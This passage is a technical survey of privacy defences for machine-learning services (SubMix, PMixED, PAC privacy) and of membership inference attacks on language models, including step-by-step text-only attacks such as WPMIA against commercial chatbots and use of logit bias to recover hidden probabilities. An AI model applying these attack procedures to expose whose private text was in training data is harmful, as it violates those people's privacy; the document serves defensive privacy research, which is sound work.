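A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token counts as an answer. A single reply can contain hundreds of tokens, so a privacy budget that would last a classifier for months may last a language model only a few replies.

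Language models normally choose each token at random from a list of probabilities. This randomness can replace added noise if the probabilities barely depend on any one record, because the chosen token then reveals little about that record. SubMix and PMixED both limit this dependence by mixing the probabilities from models trained on the private text with those from a public model that was not trained on it.

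Suppose a private model fine-tuned on medical notes gives "diabetes" a probability of 0.60 as the next token, and the public model gives it 0.10. A blend of 20% private model and 80% public model gives 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20. The token is twice as likely as under the public model, instead of six times.

*Submix* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) splits the private text into parts, keeping each user's text within one part, and fine-tunes a separate model on each half of every part. For every token, the service compares the predictions of the two models from each part. If they agree, neither prediction is likely to depend on something memorised from one user, so the service gives the fine-tuned models a large weight. If they disagree, it relies more on the public model. The service also calculates how much the answer would have changed without each part of the data and subtracts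 this from that part's privacy budget. Once any part has used up its budget, the service uses only the public model.

In *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) present **PMixED**, which uses 80 models fine-tuned on separate parts of the text. For each token, the service selects each model with a probability of 3%, which adds uncertainty about whose data it used. It blends each selected model's predictions with those of a public model, giving the private model as much weight as it can while keeping the blend within a fixed distance of the public predictions. It then averages the blends and draws a token from the result. About 9% of the time, it selects no private model and uses only the public one. The distance limit depends on the total ε divided by the number of tokens, so the total privacy loss is known in advance.

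Both teams fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. The table shows the results for 1,024 tokens.

| System | Public model | With protection | Fine-tuned, no protection | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
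| SubMix, ε = 2 | 37.5 | 26.9 | 20.0 | 61% |
| PMixED, ε = 8 | 38.63 | 31.95 | 25.11 | 49% |

The two values of ε are not comparable because Ginart and colleagues used a different scale for ε and a relaxed definition of privacy, based on the parts into which they had split the data. By the conversion they give for ordinary differential privacy, 2 on that scale corresponds to about 13.5 with δ = 10⁻⁵. Flemings and colleagues object that SubMix needed its own definition because it can run out of privacy budget at a point that depends on the private data. PMixED meets the standard definition and protects a whole eightieth of the text at once, but at ε = 8 the cap on an attacker's accuracy is still 99.97%. With an ε between 2 and 4, PMixED's text quality came close to that of the public model.

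In practice, SubMix may protect better than its formal limit suggests. Ginart and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences that each contained a random secret number of two to five digits. At least 90% of the numbers that the unprotected model produced were real secrets. SubMix prevented this attack even at an ε of 100 on its own scale. However, the attack tried to extract secrets, which is harder for an attacker than membership inference.

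At these budgets, blending did better than the alternatives. SubMix improved on the public model at ε = 2, while DP-SGD and two older voting methods did not, even for one token. PMixED's perplexity was about 1 point lower than DP-SGD's on the Wikipedia text and 3 points lower on a collection of news sentences. In 2020, van der Maaten and Hannun found that private prediction outperforms private training only at small query budgets, but Flemings and colleagues describe them as finding that it can do so at large ones, and say the PMixED result agrees.

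The advantage shrinks as the service generates more text. Raising PMixED's budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens worsened perplexity by only 1.6 points, but 8,192 tokens is about 40 replies of 200 tokens each. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested PMixED with budgets of 100 to a million tokens, choosing ε to meet a set cap on membership inference. It never kept more than 56% of the improvement from fine-tuning, and at a million tokens it kept only 1% to 3%, which leaves little benefit over offering the public model. AdaPMixED, a later version, counts less privacy loss for tokens on which the private models reveal little, but the total privacy loss then depends on what customers ask.

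Private next-token prediction suits jobs with a known length better than an open-ended service. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes using it to generate synthetic datasets. A language model receives many prompts in parallel, each with different private examples, and a differentially private procedure combines the predictions to choose each token. The operator adds up the privacy loss from all the tokens once, when the dataset is finished, and can then share the text or train other models on it without further privacy loss.

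## Noise fitted to how stable the predictions are: PAC privacy

Differential privacy scales the noise to the largest change any one record could make to an answer, which is why noisy votes become useless after a limited number of queries. But a good classifier usually gives the same answer to an easy query whichever records it was trained on, and such an answer reveals little about any of them. In PAC privacy, the operator therefore measures how much the answers vary across possible training sets and adds noise in proportion.

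Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas introduced the definition in *PAC Privacy* (2022). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. Zhu and colleagues extended the idea to services that answer long series of queries. Their image classifier can answer a million queries with 87.79% accuracy, and no attack on those answers can infer membership with more than 51.08% accuracy.

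### A secret choice among 128 training sets

The guarantee only works if the attacker is uncertain about the training set, so the operator creates that uncertainty:

1. Form 128 overlapping training sets from a pool of records, putting each record in 64 of them at random.
2. Train one model on each set, with fixed random seeds so that the models differ only because of their data.
3. Secretly pick one of the 128 sets at random. Its model answers every query, and the other 127 models only help to set the noise.

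Each record therefore has a 50% chance of being in the secret set. The attacker may know the pool, all 128 sets, all the models and the noise rule, but not which set the operator picked.

The operator makes this choice once. If they picked a new set for every query, the service would soon have used almost every record, and an attacker who called everyone a member would almost always be right.

### How the budget limits an attacker

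The privacy budget is a limit on mutual information, which measures how much the answers R change an attacker's beliefs about the secret set S:

I(S; R) = average of log(probability of S after seeing R / probability of S before).

Mutual information is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is 0 if the answers give the attacker no information about the secret set, and log 128 = 4.85 if the attacker can always identify the set from them.

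The same measure works for a single record. If an attacker starts at 50% and the answers let them guess a person's membership correctly 75% of the time, the answers must have revealed at least 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5) = 0.13 nats. In general, if B is the total budget and p is the attacker's accuracy, then

p × log(p/0.5) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/0.5) ≤ B.

Zhu and colleagues allow each answer 2⁻³² nats, or about 0.00000000023. A million answers then use 0.00023 nats. When p is close to 0.5, the left-hand side is about 2(p − 0.5)², so

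p ≤ 0.5 + √(0.00023/2) = 0.5108.

Because of the square root, four times as many queries only double the attacker's maximum advantage over guessing. The cap reaches 73.11% after about 477 million queries, the same as for differential privacy with ε = 1. After about 3 billion, it reaches 100% and no longer guarantees any protection.

### The noise rule

For an answer that is a single number, *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026), which applies PAC privacy to databases, gives the rule as

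noise variance = variance of the answer across the possible training sets / (2b),

where b is the budget for that answer. The rule works because adding Gaussian noise to a number limits the mutual information to ½ log(1 + variance/noise variance), which is never more than variance/(2 × noise variance). The rule sets this last quantity equal to b.

A classifier needs a version for several numbers. Zhu and colleagues write each model's predicted class as a list with a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other. They find the independent directions in which the 128 lists vary, with variances λ₁ to λₖ, and add noise with variance

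√λᵢ × (√λ₁ + … + √λₖ) / (2b)

in direction i. The service returns the class with the highest noisy entry. If all 128 models predict the same class, the variance is zero and the answer needs no noise.

The table shows how often the noise would change the secret model's answer to a two-class query, calculated from the rule for an attacker who has not yet learned anything.

| Budget per query | All 128 models agree | 127 against 1 | 96 against 32 |
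|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁴ | 0% | 2% | 34% |
| 2⁻⁸ | 0% | 31% | 46% |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 0% | 49% | 50% |
| 2⁻³² | 0% | 50% | 50% |

At the strictest budget, the service in effect gives its real answer when all the models agree and picks at random among their answers when even one differs.

In *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) prove that the ½ log formula equals the true leakage only if the noisy output follows a Gaussian distribution, which is rare in practice. Otherwise, the noise rule makes the service add more noise than its budget requires. They propose choosing the noise by modelling a contest between the operator and an attacker, and report more accurate results for the same privacy. In *PAC Privacy and Black Box Privatization* (2025), Xiao and Devadas acknowledge that many of the framework's bounds are still conservative.

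### Users who learn from earlier answers

Applying the rule to each answer separately does not protect against a user who chooses queries in the light of earlier answers. The total leak from two answers is

I(S; R₁) + I(S; R₂ | R₁),

where the second term is what the second answer reveals to someone who has already seen the first.

In an invented example, model 5 classifies a tissue image as malignant, and the other 127 classify it as benign. For someone who thinks all 128 models are equally likely to be the secret one, the variance of the answer is 0.0078. If an attacker's earlier queries have raised the probability of model 5 to 50%, the variance for that attacker is 0.25, or 32 times as large. With a budget of 2⁻⁸ nats, an answer with noise based on the smaller variance would leak about 0.11 nats to the attacker, nearly 30 times the budget.

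Earlier work avoided the problem by requiring all the queries in advance or by drawing a new secret each time. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani report that *PAC-Private Databases* (Sridhar, Noguera and colleagues, 2026) redraws the data for each answer, which doesn't suit a model whose training set stays the same. Xiao's 2024 doctoral thesis covers a secret that stays the same and users who adapt their queries to earlier answers. But Zhu and colleagues show that with its method, the operator must either add enough noise for every belief an attacker might hold, which loses the benefit of stable predictions, or accept a leakage bound that grows with the square of the number of queries.

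Zhu and colleagues solve this by having the operator keep track of what the best-informed attacker would believe. The service starts by giving each of the 128 sets a probability of 1/128, and then handles each query as follows:

1. Run the query through all 128 models and calculate the variance of their answers, weighting each model by its current probability.
2. Add noise to the secret model's answer according to that variance.
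3. Return the class with the highest noisy entry.
4. Multiply each model's probability by how likely the noisy answer would have been if that model were the secret one, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

In the example, the service would know that model 5 had reached 50% and would add noise with 32 times the variance.

The operator doesn't need to know the attacker's strategy. As long as the attacker learns about the secret set only through the service's answers, these probabilities match the beliefs of a perfect attacker who also sees the noisy entries behind each label. Each answer therefore adds at most b to the total leak, whatever queries the attacker chooses.

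### What it costs in accuracy

The table compares ordinary models trained on the whole pool with models trained on a secret half of it, first without noise and then with noise at two budgets.

| Data | Whole pool, no noise | Secret half, no noise | 2⁻⁸ per query | 2⁻³² per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 2 classes | 87.39% | 87.17% | 86.68% | 85.84% |
| Bank customers, 2 classes | 91.98% | 91.69% | 91.02% | 90.29% |
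| CIFAR-10 photographs | 97.37% | 95.80% | 93.52% | 87.79% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 84.02% | 77.79% | 75.56% | 56.11% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 87.10% | 85.13% | 84.46% | 69.10% |
| News articles, 4 classes | 91.61% | 90.44% | 87.95% | 79.25% |

On CIFAR-10, training on half the data lowers accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and the noise lowers it by another 8. The defence barely reduces accuracy on the census and bank data but reduces it much more on the film reviews and CIFAR-100. Almost all of the loss occurs by 2⁻¹⁶, because by then the noise has made nearly every disputed answer random.

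The errors occur on the harder queries. For the film reviews, an accuracy of 69.10% implies that the models often disagree. If they were right about 95% of the reviews on which they all agreed, they would agree on only about 42% of reviews, and the service would choose a label at random for the rest. A customer who sees only the label cannot tell which answers were random.

The strict budget also works only for labels, because the models' scores vary from model to model even when the predicted class doesn't. When Zhu and colleagues added the noise to the scores instead, accuracy at 2⁻³² fell to 33.41% on CIFAR-10 and to 50.04%, no better than guessing, on the film reviews. At 2⁻⁸, noisy scores gave about the same accuracy as noisy labels, but that budget allows only 28 queries before the cap reaches 73.11%.

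For comparison, the best result Zhu and colleagues cite for DP-SGD without public data is 72.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. The accuracy of noisy votes with a cap of 73.11% fell to that of random guessing as the number of queries grew, but a model trained with DP-SGD has no query limit.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 service with up to a million queries. The attacker knew all 128 models and used the best possible rule for inferring membership from the answers. At 2⁻³², the attack was right 49.85% of the time, no better than guessing. At 2⁻¹⁶, it was right 64.86% of the time, still well below the cap, which had already risen to 100%. The queries were random pictures from the pool. An attacker who chose them more carefully could learn more, but the cap would still hold.

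Training 128 models on half the data each takes about 64 times as much computation as training one model on all of it. The operator also has to compute 128 predictions for every query instead of one, though the models can run in parallel, so customers need not wait much longer. Using fewer models would take less computation but make the secret set easier to guess. With 128 models, a random guess is right 0.78% of the time, and the budget limits an attacker's chance of guessing correctly to 0.98% after a million queries.

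### Distilling a model that anyone can query

As with PATE, an operator can avoid the query limit by training a student model on the private answers. Zhu and colleagues sent their CIFAR-10 service 210,000 unlabelled photographs from the public ImageNet collection, at 2⁻³² nats each. The service labelled only 58.66% of them correctly, because they differ from the CIFAR-10 photographs.

The operator knew how much noise each answer had received, so they then tested whether the noise could have changed the label. They kept an answer only if the test ruled out every other class, with at most a 1% chance of keeping a label that the noise had changed. About 40% of the photographs passed, and more than 95% of their labels were correct.

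The student trained on these photographs classified 91.86% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, four points more than the service that had labelled its training data. The 210,000 labels used 0.000049 nats in total, which caps the success rate of membership inference at 50.49% however often people query the student. A student trained on only 5,000 photographs had an accuracy of 64.01%.

The ImageNet photographs show the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10, but Zhu and colleagues knew of no similar collection for their other five tasks. A model trained on public ImageNet data and fine-tuned with DP-SGD has reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, but that method needs labelled public data.

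### Generating text

In September 2026, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani extended the method to language models. Their pool contained 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 planted test strings. Each of the 128 models was a copy of GPT-2 with its own LoRA parameters, trained on one of the 128 sets.

For each token, the public GPT-2 model selects 200 candidates, and each adapted model votes for one of them. The service adds noise to the secret model's vote according to how much the 128 votes differ, then appends the winning token to the text.

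All 128 models sample their tokens using the same random numbers, so models with similar probabilities usually sample the same token. If each model sampled independently, their tokens would differ even when their probabilities were almost the same.

The table shows how often each system predicted the next token correctly, either by taking the most likely token or by sampling.

| System | Most likely token | Sampled token |
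|---|---|---|
| Public model | 38.16% | 25.56% |
| Fine-tuned on the whole pool, no protection | 43.92% | 31.49% |
| Secret half, no noise | 42.81% | 30.68% |
| Secret half, 2⁻³² nats per token | 42.44% | 30.57% |

The protected service kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning when it chose the most likely token and 84% when it sampled. At this budget, it could generate a million tokens, or 5,000 replies of 200 tokens, before the cap on the success rate of membership inference reached 51.08%.

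Where the models disagreed, the median standard deviation of the noise rose from 1.3 at 2⁻⁴ to about 21,000 at 2⁻³², and the share of these tokens that the noise changed rose from 26% to 52%. But when each model chose its most likely token, all the models agreed at about 83% of positions, and those positions needed no noise. In a separate test with sampling, 70% of the disputed positions had no votes for the correct token, so the noise could not make those predictions worse.

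Always taking the most likely token made the text very repetitive. On a measure of repeated three-token phrases, 256-token passages from the protected service scored 0.825, compared with 0.047 for human writing. The unprotected model scored 0.836, so the noise did not cause the repetition. With sampling, the protected service scored about 0.05, and its words were as varied as those in human text.

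Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani estimated that the service leaked about 17% of what its budget allowed, probably because tokens on which all the models agree reveal nothing but still use up budget. They could estimate the leak directly from how much the tracked probabilities changed because there are only 128 possible secrets.

Generation took 29.7 milliseconds per token, five times as long as with a single model. Running the models took almost all of this time, and the privacy calculations took 0.2 milliseconds.

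Even over a million tokens, the service kept 98% of the improvement its models achieved without noise, while PMixED, with the same cap on attack accuracy, kept at most 3%. The small pool limited the test to 32 private models instead of the usual 80, which may have put PMixED at a disadvantage. The test also used a small, old model, GPT-2, and only one collection of text.

### What the cap leaves out

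The 50% starting point is realistic because the operator draws the secret set at random. The cap no longer holds if the attacker learns about the set from another source, such as a leaked list of files or another model trained on the same set.

A bigger gap is that the guarantee covers membership of the secret set but not of the pool. If the pool contains only cancer patients, learning that someone is in it reveals that they are a cancer patient.

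The noise can even help an attacker find out whether a picture is in the pool. Suppose the pool contains a picture of a frog labelled "truck". The 64 models trained on it may predict "truck" and the other 64 "frog". If an attacker repeats the query, the noise makes the answer switch between the two. Without the picture in the pool, all the models would probably predict "frog", and the answer would stay the same. The switching reveals almost nothing about the secret set, but it strongly suggests that the picture is in the pool.

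Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found something similar when they forced the 64 models whose sets contained a planted string to reproduce it perfectly. At 2⁻¹⁶ nats, the service produced the string about half the time whether or not the secret set contained it, so an attacker could not tell the two cases apart from the answer. They conclude that the guarantee limits what an attacker can infer about the secret set but does not stop the service from repeating private text. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits what the answers reveal about whether a record is anywhere in the private data.

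Mutual information is also an average, so it allows rare but serious leaks. Zhang and Vorobeychik give the example of a system that occasionally publishes its secret outright. In about one deployment in 21,000, a service could reveal which of the 128 sets it used and still stay within a total budget of 0.00023 nats, although the noise rule doesn't produce such a service.

Zhu and colleagues describe their million-query PAC privacy guarantee as matching differential privacy with ε = 0.04, because both cap an attacker's average accuracy at 51.08%. The two guarantees differ much more in how many members an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging few non-members. The table gives the limits calculated from each guarantee at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

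| Cap on average accuracy | Members identified: mutual-information budget | Members identified: differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 51.08% | At most 0.29% | At most 0.10% (ε = 0.04) |
| 73.11% | At most 29% | At most 0.27% (ε = 1) |

With Gaussian noise, the service probably leaks much less here than its budget allows. But the budget alone does not rule out an attack that confidently identifies 29% of members after 477 million queries.

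Zhu and colleagues accept that differential privacy gives the stronger guarantee, but they argue that PAC privacy is more practical because it works with any model and adds less noise when predictions are stable. Xiao and Devadas add that the cap also holds for attackers who know less than the guarantee assumes, since they cannot do better than an attacker who knows everything except the secret. This addresses doubts about how much a real attacker would know, but it doesn't extend the protection to the pool.

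## Language-model services that withhold token probabilities

PAC privacy and private next-token prediction both require the operator to train and run dozens of models. A company that sells access to a language model can instead return the generated text and withhold the token probabilities, which is much cheaper.

Withholding token probabilities is the language-model counterpart of hiding a classifier's scores, since the probabilities from which the model draws each token are a prediction vector. A service that returns only text resembles a classifier that returns only labels, except that repeating a prompt can produce a different token each time, so an attacker can estimate the hidden probabilities by counting how often each token appears.

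### From token probabilities to a membership score

Services that reveal these probabilities report their natural logarithms, the token log-probabilities. For a text of N tokens, the basic membership score is the average

(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁ … x_N₋₁)],

where each term is the log-probability of the actual next token given everything before it. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, describe an attack that converts this average to perplexity, by raising e to the power of minus the average, and calls a text a member if its perplexity is below a threshold.

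Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a model's training data included the sentence "The patient takes warfarin daily". The table gives invented probabilities for each word after the first, treating each word as one token.

| Next word | Model trained on the sentence | Model not trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| patient | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| takes | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| warfarin | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| daily | 0.40 | 0.40 |
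| Average log-probability | −1.96 | −2.43 |
| Perplexity | 7.1 | 11.4 |

Most of the difference comes from "warfarin", the hardest word to guess. The Min-K% attack uses this by averaging only the least likely tokens. With K set to 25%, it would use "warfarin" alone, and the gap between the two models would grow from 0.47 to 1.61.

A perplexity threshold, like a fixed threshold on a classifier's score, can wrongly flag a text as training data because it is easy to predict. The likelihood-ratio attack that Wu and Cao describe therefore divides the probability of the whole text under the target model by its probability under a reference model. If the second column came from such a reference model, the ratio would be 6.7.

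### What commercial services return

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, customers can request the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidates for each token. The limit was five in December 2023 (OpenAI, *Using logprobs*, 2023). The interface gives these figures only for text the model generates, so an attacker who wants to score a sentence has to work through it one token at a time, sending "The" and looking for "patient" among the candidates, then sending "The patient" and looking for "takes", and so on.

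A limit of 20 candidates hides more here than returning the top three scores did on a classifier with 100 classes, because the correct class usually has the highest score, while the actual next word of a text is often unlikely. If "warfarin" had a probability of 5%, it would always be listed, because 21 tokens cannot each have a probability that high. At 1% it could be missing, and the attacker would know only that its probability was no higher than that of the last candidate listed.

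OpenAI's newer models mostly withhold even the 20 candidates. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced on September 3 that GPT-6 Astra does not support log-probabilities. *Using GPT-6* tells customers to drop the log-probabilities setting whenever a model reasons before it answers. Customers cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and can then keep the setting.

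The documentation of LangChain, a software library that connects programs to language models, gives a range of 1 to 20 candidate tokens per step for Google's models. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) write that commercial interfaces typically return only generated text. They attack Claude, Gemini and GPT-5-Chat on that assumption, which may be stricter than necessary for some Google models.

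### Why providers restricted the interfaces

The OpenAI changelog gives no reason for leaving log-probabilities out of GPT-6 Astra. Users had already met the restriction in earlier models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction dates back to o1-preview and also applied to GPT-5-Chat, which was not a reasoning model. The users' explanations are guesswork, and neither the changelog nor the error message mentions the privacy of training data.

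Providers had a clearer motive when they limited what customers could request in 2024. Researchers had shown that customers could use log-probabilities to work out some of a commercial model's parameters. One way to get these log-probabilities was to use logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the logit of a chosen token. By raising hidden tokens into the visible list one after another, a customer could recover log-probabilities that the service normally left out.

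Those limits protect the company's model from copying. They may also hinder membership inference as a side effect, since the technique used for copying would also reveal the probability of a word like "warfarin". Nobody chose the limits by measuring how well they protect people in the training data.

### Counting words instead

An attacker without log-probabilities can send the same opening many times and count how often each word follows. If a word appears in 30 of 100 samples, its estimated probability is 0.30. The standard error is

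√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.046,

so the true probability probably lies between about 0.21 and 0.39.

Rare words tend to provide the most evidence, but their probabilities are much harder to measure. The table shows how often a word would not appear at all.

| True probability | Standard error with 100 samples | Missing from 10 samples | Missing from 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.046 | 3% | Practically never |
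| 0.05 | 0.022 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 90% | 37% |

When an attack estimates token probabilities from generated text, a word missing from that text gets an estimate of zero. Zero has no logarithm, so these attacks add a small constant or give partial credit for similar words.

Logit bias could help the attacker here too, on models that accept it, though the attacker would have to know how the model divides text into tokens. Adding 4.6 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.01 raises that probability to about 0.50. With 100 samples, the attacker could measure the raised probability to within about 0.05 and calculate that the original lay between roughly 0.008 and 0.012. Without the bias, 100 samples would give a range from 0 to 0.02. An operator who withholds log-probabilities for privacy should therefore consider withdrawing logit bias as well.

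Reasoning may hinder the attacker. A model that reasons first chooses its word after a passage of hidden text, which can differ each time, so the counts no longer measure how likely the word is after the opening alone.

If a service stored its answer to each prompt and reused it, an attacker could no longer estimate token probabilities by simply repeating a prompt and counting the answers. But like fixed noise, this defence is weak against altered copies of the prompt, and customers often repeat a prompt because they want a different answer.

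### Four attacks that see only text

SaMIA, which Kaneko and colleagues published in 2025, gives the model the first part of a text, has it write several continuations, and measures how many word sequences they share with the real ending. Its weakness is that the continuations soon diverge from the original, and the words after that point provide little evidence of whether the model was trained on the text.

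PETAL, by Yu He and colleagues (2025), measures how similar the model's predicted tokens are to the actual ones and uses regression to estimate token probabilities from that similarity. Yi and Li object that such methods often need the target model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which many companies keep secret.

Yi and Li's own attack, SimMIA, avoids the drift by sampling only one word at a time. After each sample, the attacker adds the original text's next word to the prompt, rather than the sampled one, and samples again. One version of the attack counts exact matches between sampled and original words, while the other gives partial credit for related words, based on the similarity of their embeddings. The attacker repeats the procedure with several known non-members placed before the text and compares the two sets of scores, because this unfamiliar text tends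 to lower members' scores more than non-members'.

In September 2026, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, improved on this with WPMIA:

1. For each position in the text, ask the model for the next word 10 to 100 times.
2. Give each sampled word a weight of e^((similarity − 1)/τ), where τ is usually 0.2. An exact match counts as 1.
3. Average the weights to estimate the probability of the actual word, take the logarithm, and average the logarithms over the whole text.
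4. Repeat this with seven known non-members in front of the text, and again with seven known members.
5. Subtract the average for the member prefix from the average for the non-member prefix, and divide by the average without a prefix.

Suppose that in ten tries the model never produces "warfarin" but produces "heparin" twice and other words eight times, with invented similarities of 0.8 for "heparin" and 0.2 for the others. Each "heparin" counts as 0.37 and each other word as 0.02, which gives an estimate of 0.09. In SimMIA, the corresponding weights would be 0.9 and 0.6, so even fairly unrelated words would add a lot to the estimate. On Pythia, an open model, the new weighting had an average AUC of 85.3%, compared with 81.2% for SimMIA's kind of similarity and 79.0% for exact matches, all with the same prefixes.

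For example, if a member's average log-probability is −2.0 without a prefix, −2.6 after a non-member prefix and −2.1 after a member prefix, its final score is (−2.6 + 2.1)/(−2.0) = 0.25. A non-member with averages of −2.5, −2.6 and −2.3 would score 0.12.

### The 42% result

Niu and colleagues tested all four attacks on open models and on three commercial ones. The table shows the share of members each attack identified at a false-positive rate of 5%. The figures for open models are averages over four models on WikiMIA, a collection of short Wikipedia texts. The figures for commercial models come from a newer collection, WikiMIA-25.

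| Attack | Open models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaMIA | 8.7% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| PETAL | 14.6% | – | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| SimMIA, similar words | 16.0% | 6.2% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| SimMIA, exact matches | 24.9% | 6.2% | 30.2% | 73.3% |
| WPMIA | 35.2% | 22.1% | 36.5% | 67.3% |

WPMIA averages 42.0% across the three commercial models, compared with 36.6% for SimMIA with exact matches. SimMIA did better on GPT-5-Chat, while most of WPMIA's advantage came from Claude. Because WPMIA's results range from 22.1% to 67.3%, its average is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve on any particular service.

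The test set was also small, with 120 members and 120 non-members. Setting aside seven of each for the prefixes left 113 of each. At a 5% false-positive rate, about five non-members are wrongly flagged, and five errors in 113 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 10%. The 22.1% for Claude represents 25 texts, and sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 15% to 31%.

The attack needed about 1,000 requests for each text of only 32 words. Testing the whole set cost $78 on Gemini, $241 on Claude and $267 on GPT-5-Chat, so an attacker would pay at most a little over $1 per text. Someone could easily afford to check one suspected document, but checking a million could cost more than $1 million. The requests also form a conspicuous pattern, because each is for a single word after an opening that hardly changes.

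The table gives the AUC of WPMIA and of two attacks that use token probabilities, to help judge what withholding them achieves. One uses the plain average log-probability. The other, ReCaLL, compares the averages with and without a prefix of non-members.

| Test | Samples per word in WPMIA | Plain average | ReCaLL | WPMIA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, four open models | 100 | 65.0% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
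| MIMIR, Pythia | 100 | 74.4% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| WikiMIA-25, Pythia | 10 | 73.0% | 96.1% | 89.0% |
| WikiMIA-25, Qwen3 | 10 | 59.1% | 91.0% | 65.9% |

Hiding the probabilities lowered the best attack's AUC by about one point or less when the attacker took 100 samples per word, but by 7 points on Pythia and 25 on Qwen3, a more recent model, when it took ten. On Pythia, WPMIA's AUC for the 32-word texts in WikiMIA rose from 68% with ten samples to 84% with 100. Limiting queries could therefore make the defence considerably more useful, much as it does against label-only attacks on classifiers.

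### Old texts against new ones

All these figures are valid only if the tests measure membership. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that they do. It reports that many benchmarks take members from before a certain date and non-members from after it, so a classifier can use the texts to tell the groups apart without querying the model.

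This objection also applies to WikiMIA-25. Yi and Li took its members from Wikipedia events added in 2015 and 2016, and its non-members from events added between March and September 2025. A classifier could identify some of the non-members just by checking whether a text mentions 2025. Niu and colleagues report no test of this kind, so nobody can tell from their results how much of the 42% a classifier could match without querying the model.

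Evidence from similar benchmarks is discouraging. *FiMMIA* (2025) describes a check that trains a simple classifier on features of the data alone. Members and non-members differed severely in most of the recent benchmarks it covered, apparently including WikiMIA-24, which Yi and Li used as the template for WikiMIA-25.

The model's knowledge can produce the same effect even though WPMIA does not look for dates directly. A model may predict a sentence about the 2016 Olympics well because its training data included thousands of other documents about the Games, even if it did not include the Wikipedia passage in question. The attack would then have detected that the training data covers 2016 but not the summer of 2025, which anyone could learn from the model's published training cutoff.

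The prefixes make this problem worse. The non-member prefix consists of texts about 2025, which may make other texts about 2025 easier to predict, even for a model that saw none of them in training. The member prefix may do the same for texts about 2015 and 2016. WPMIA's score would then partly measure which prefix a text resembles.

The results fit this explanation. On WikiMIA and WikiMIA-25, putting non-members in front of the text raised the AUC of an attack with full probabilities by 20 to 32 points. It brought no gain on MIMIR, whose members and non-members come from the same kinds of source, such as scientific papers and discussion forums. (Both teams used a version of MIMIR that filters texts by shared seven-word sequences, so the two groups may still differ in other ways.)

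Niu and colleagues' own checks also suggest that the score measures similarity. On Pythia, WPMIA had an AUC of 59% without prefixes and 85% with them. When they replaced the Wikipedia prefixes with correctly labelled prefixes of computer code, the AUC dropped to 57%. They conclude that the prefixes have to match the subject of the text, but a score that measured similarity would be expected to drop too. When they swapped three of the seven texts between the two prefixes, the AUC fell to 49%.

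This does not prove that the attack detects only dates. A good control would run the attack on a model trained on both groups of texts, or on neither. If the attack still separated the groups, the score would be measuring something other than membership. Researchers can no longer rely on GPT-5-Chat for this test, because OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for July 2026.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that measuring an attack's false-positive rate requires texts that could equally well have been in the training data but were left out by chance. Such texts may not exist for a particular newspaper article. Without them, the paper argues, nobody can know how often an attack makes false accusations, however good the attack is. It also cites several studies in which existing attacks became largely ineffective once the researchers removed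 other differences between the training texts and the texts they were compared with.

This objection applies less to the comparison between attacks with and without probabilities, because both are tested on the same texts. The comparison is still evidence that an attacker with enough samples can recover most of the information the log-probabilities reveal, but it does not establish that this information identifies individual training texts.

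### Pretrained models remember the order of their data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using randomness in the training process. It tests whether a model derives from another developer's model, relying on the fact that language models remember examples from late in training better than earlier ones.

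The original developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text in a random sample of the training data, then checks whether texts from later in the training run tend to have higher probabilities. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so an unrelated model should show this pattern only by chance, and the developer can calculate how likely that is. The date or subject of the texts cannot explain the result, because the order is random.

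The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing a pattern this strong in an unrelated model was around one in 100 million or less. The models had kept traces of the order of their original training data even after further training on other data.

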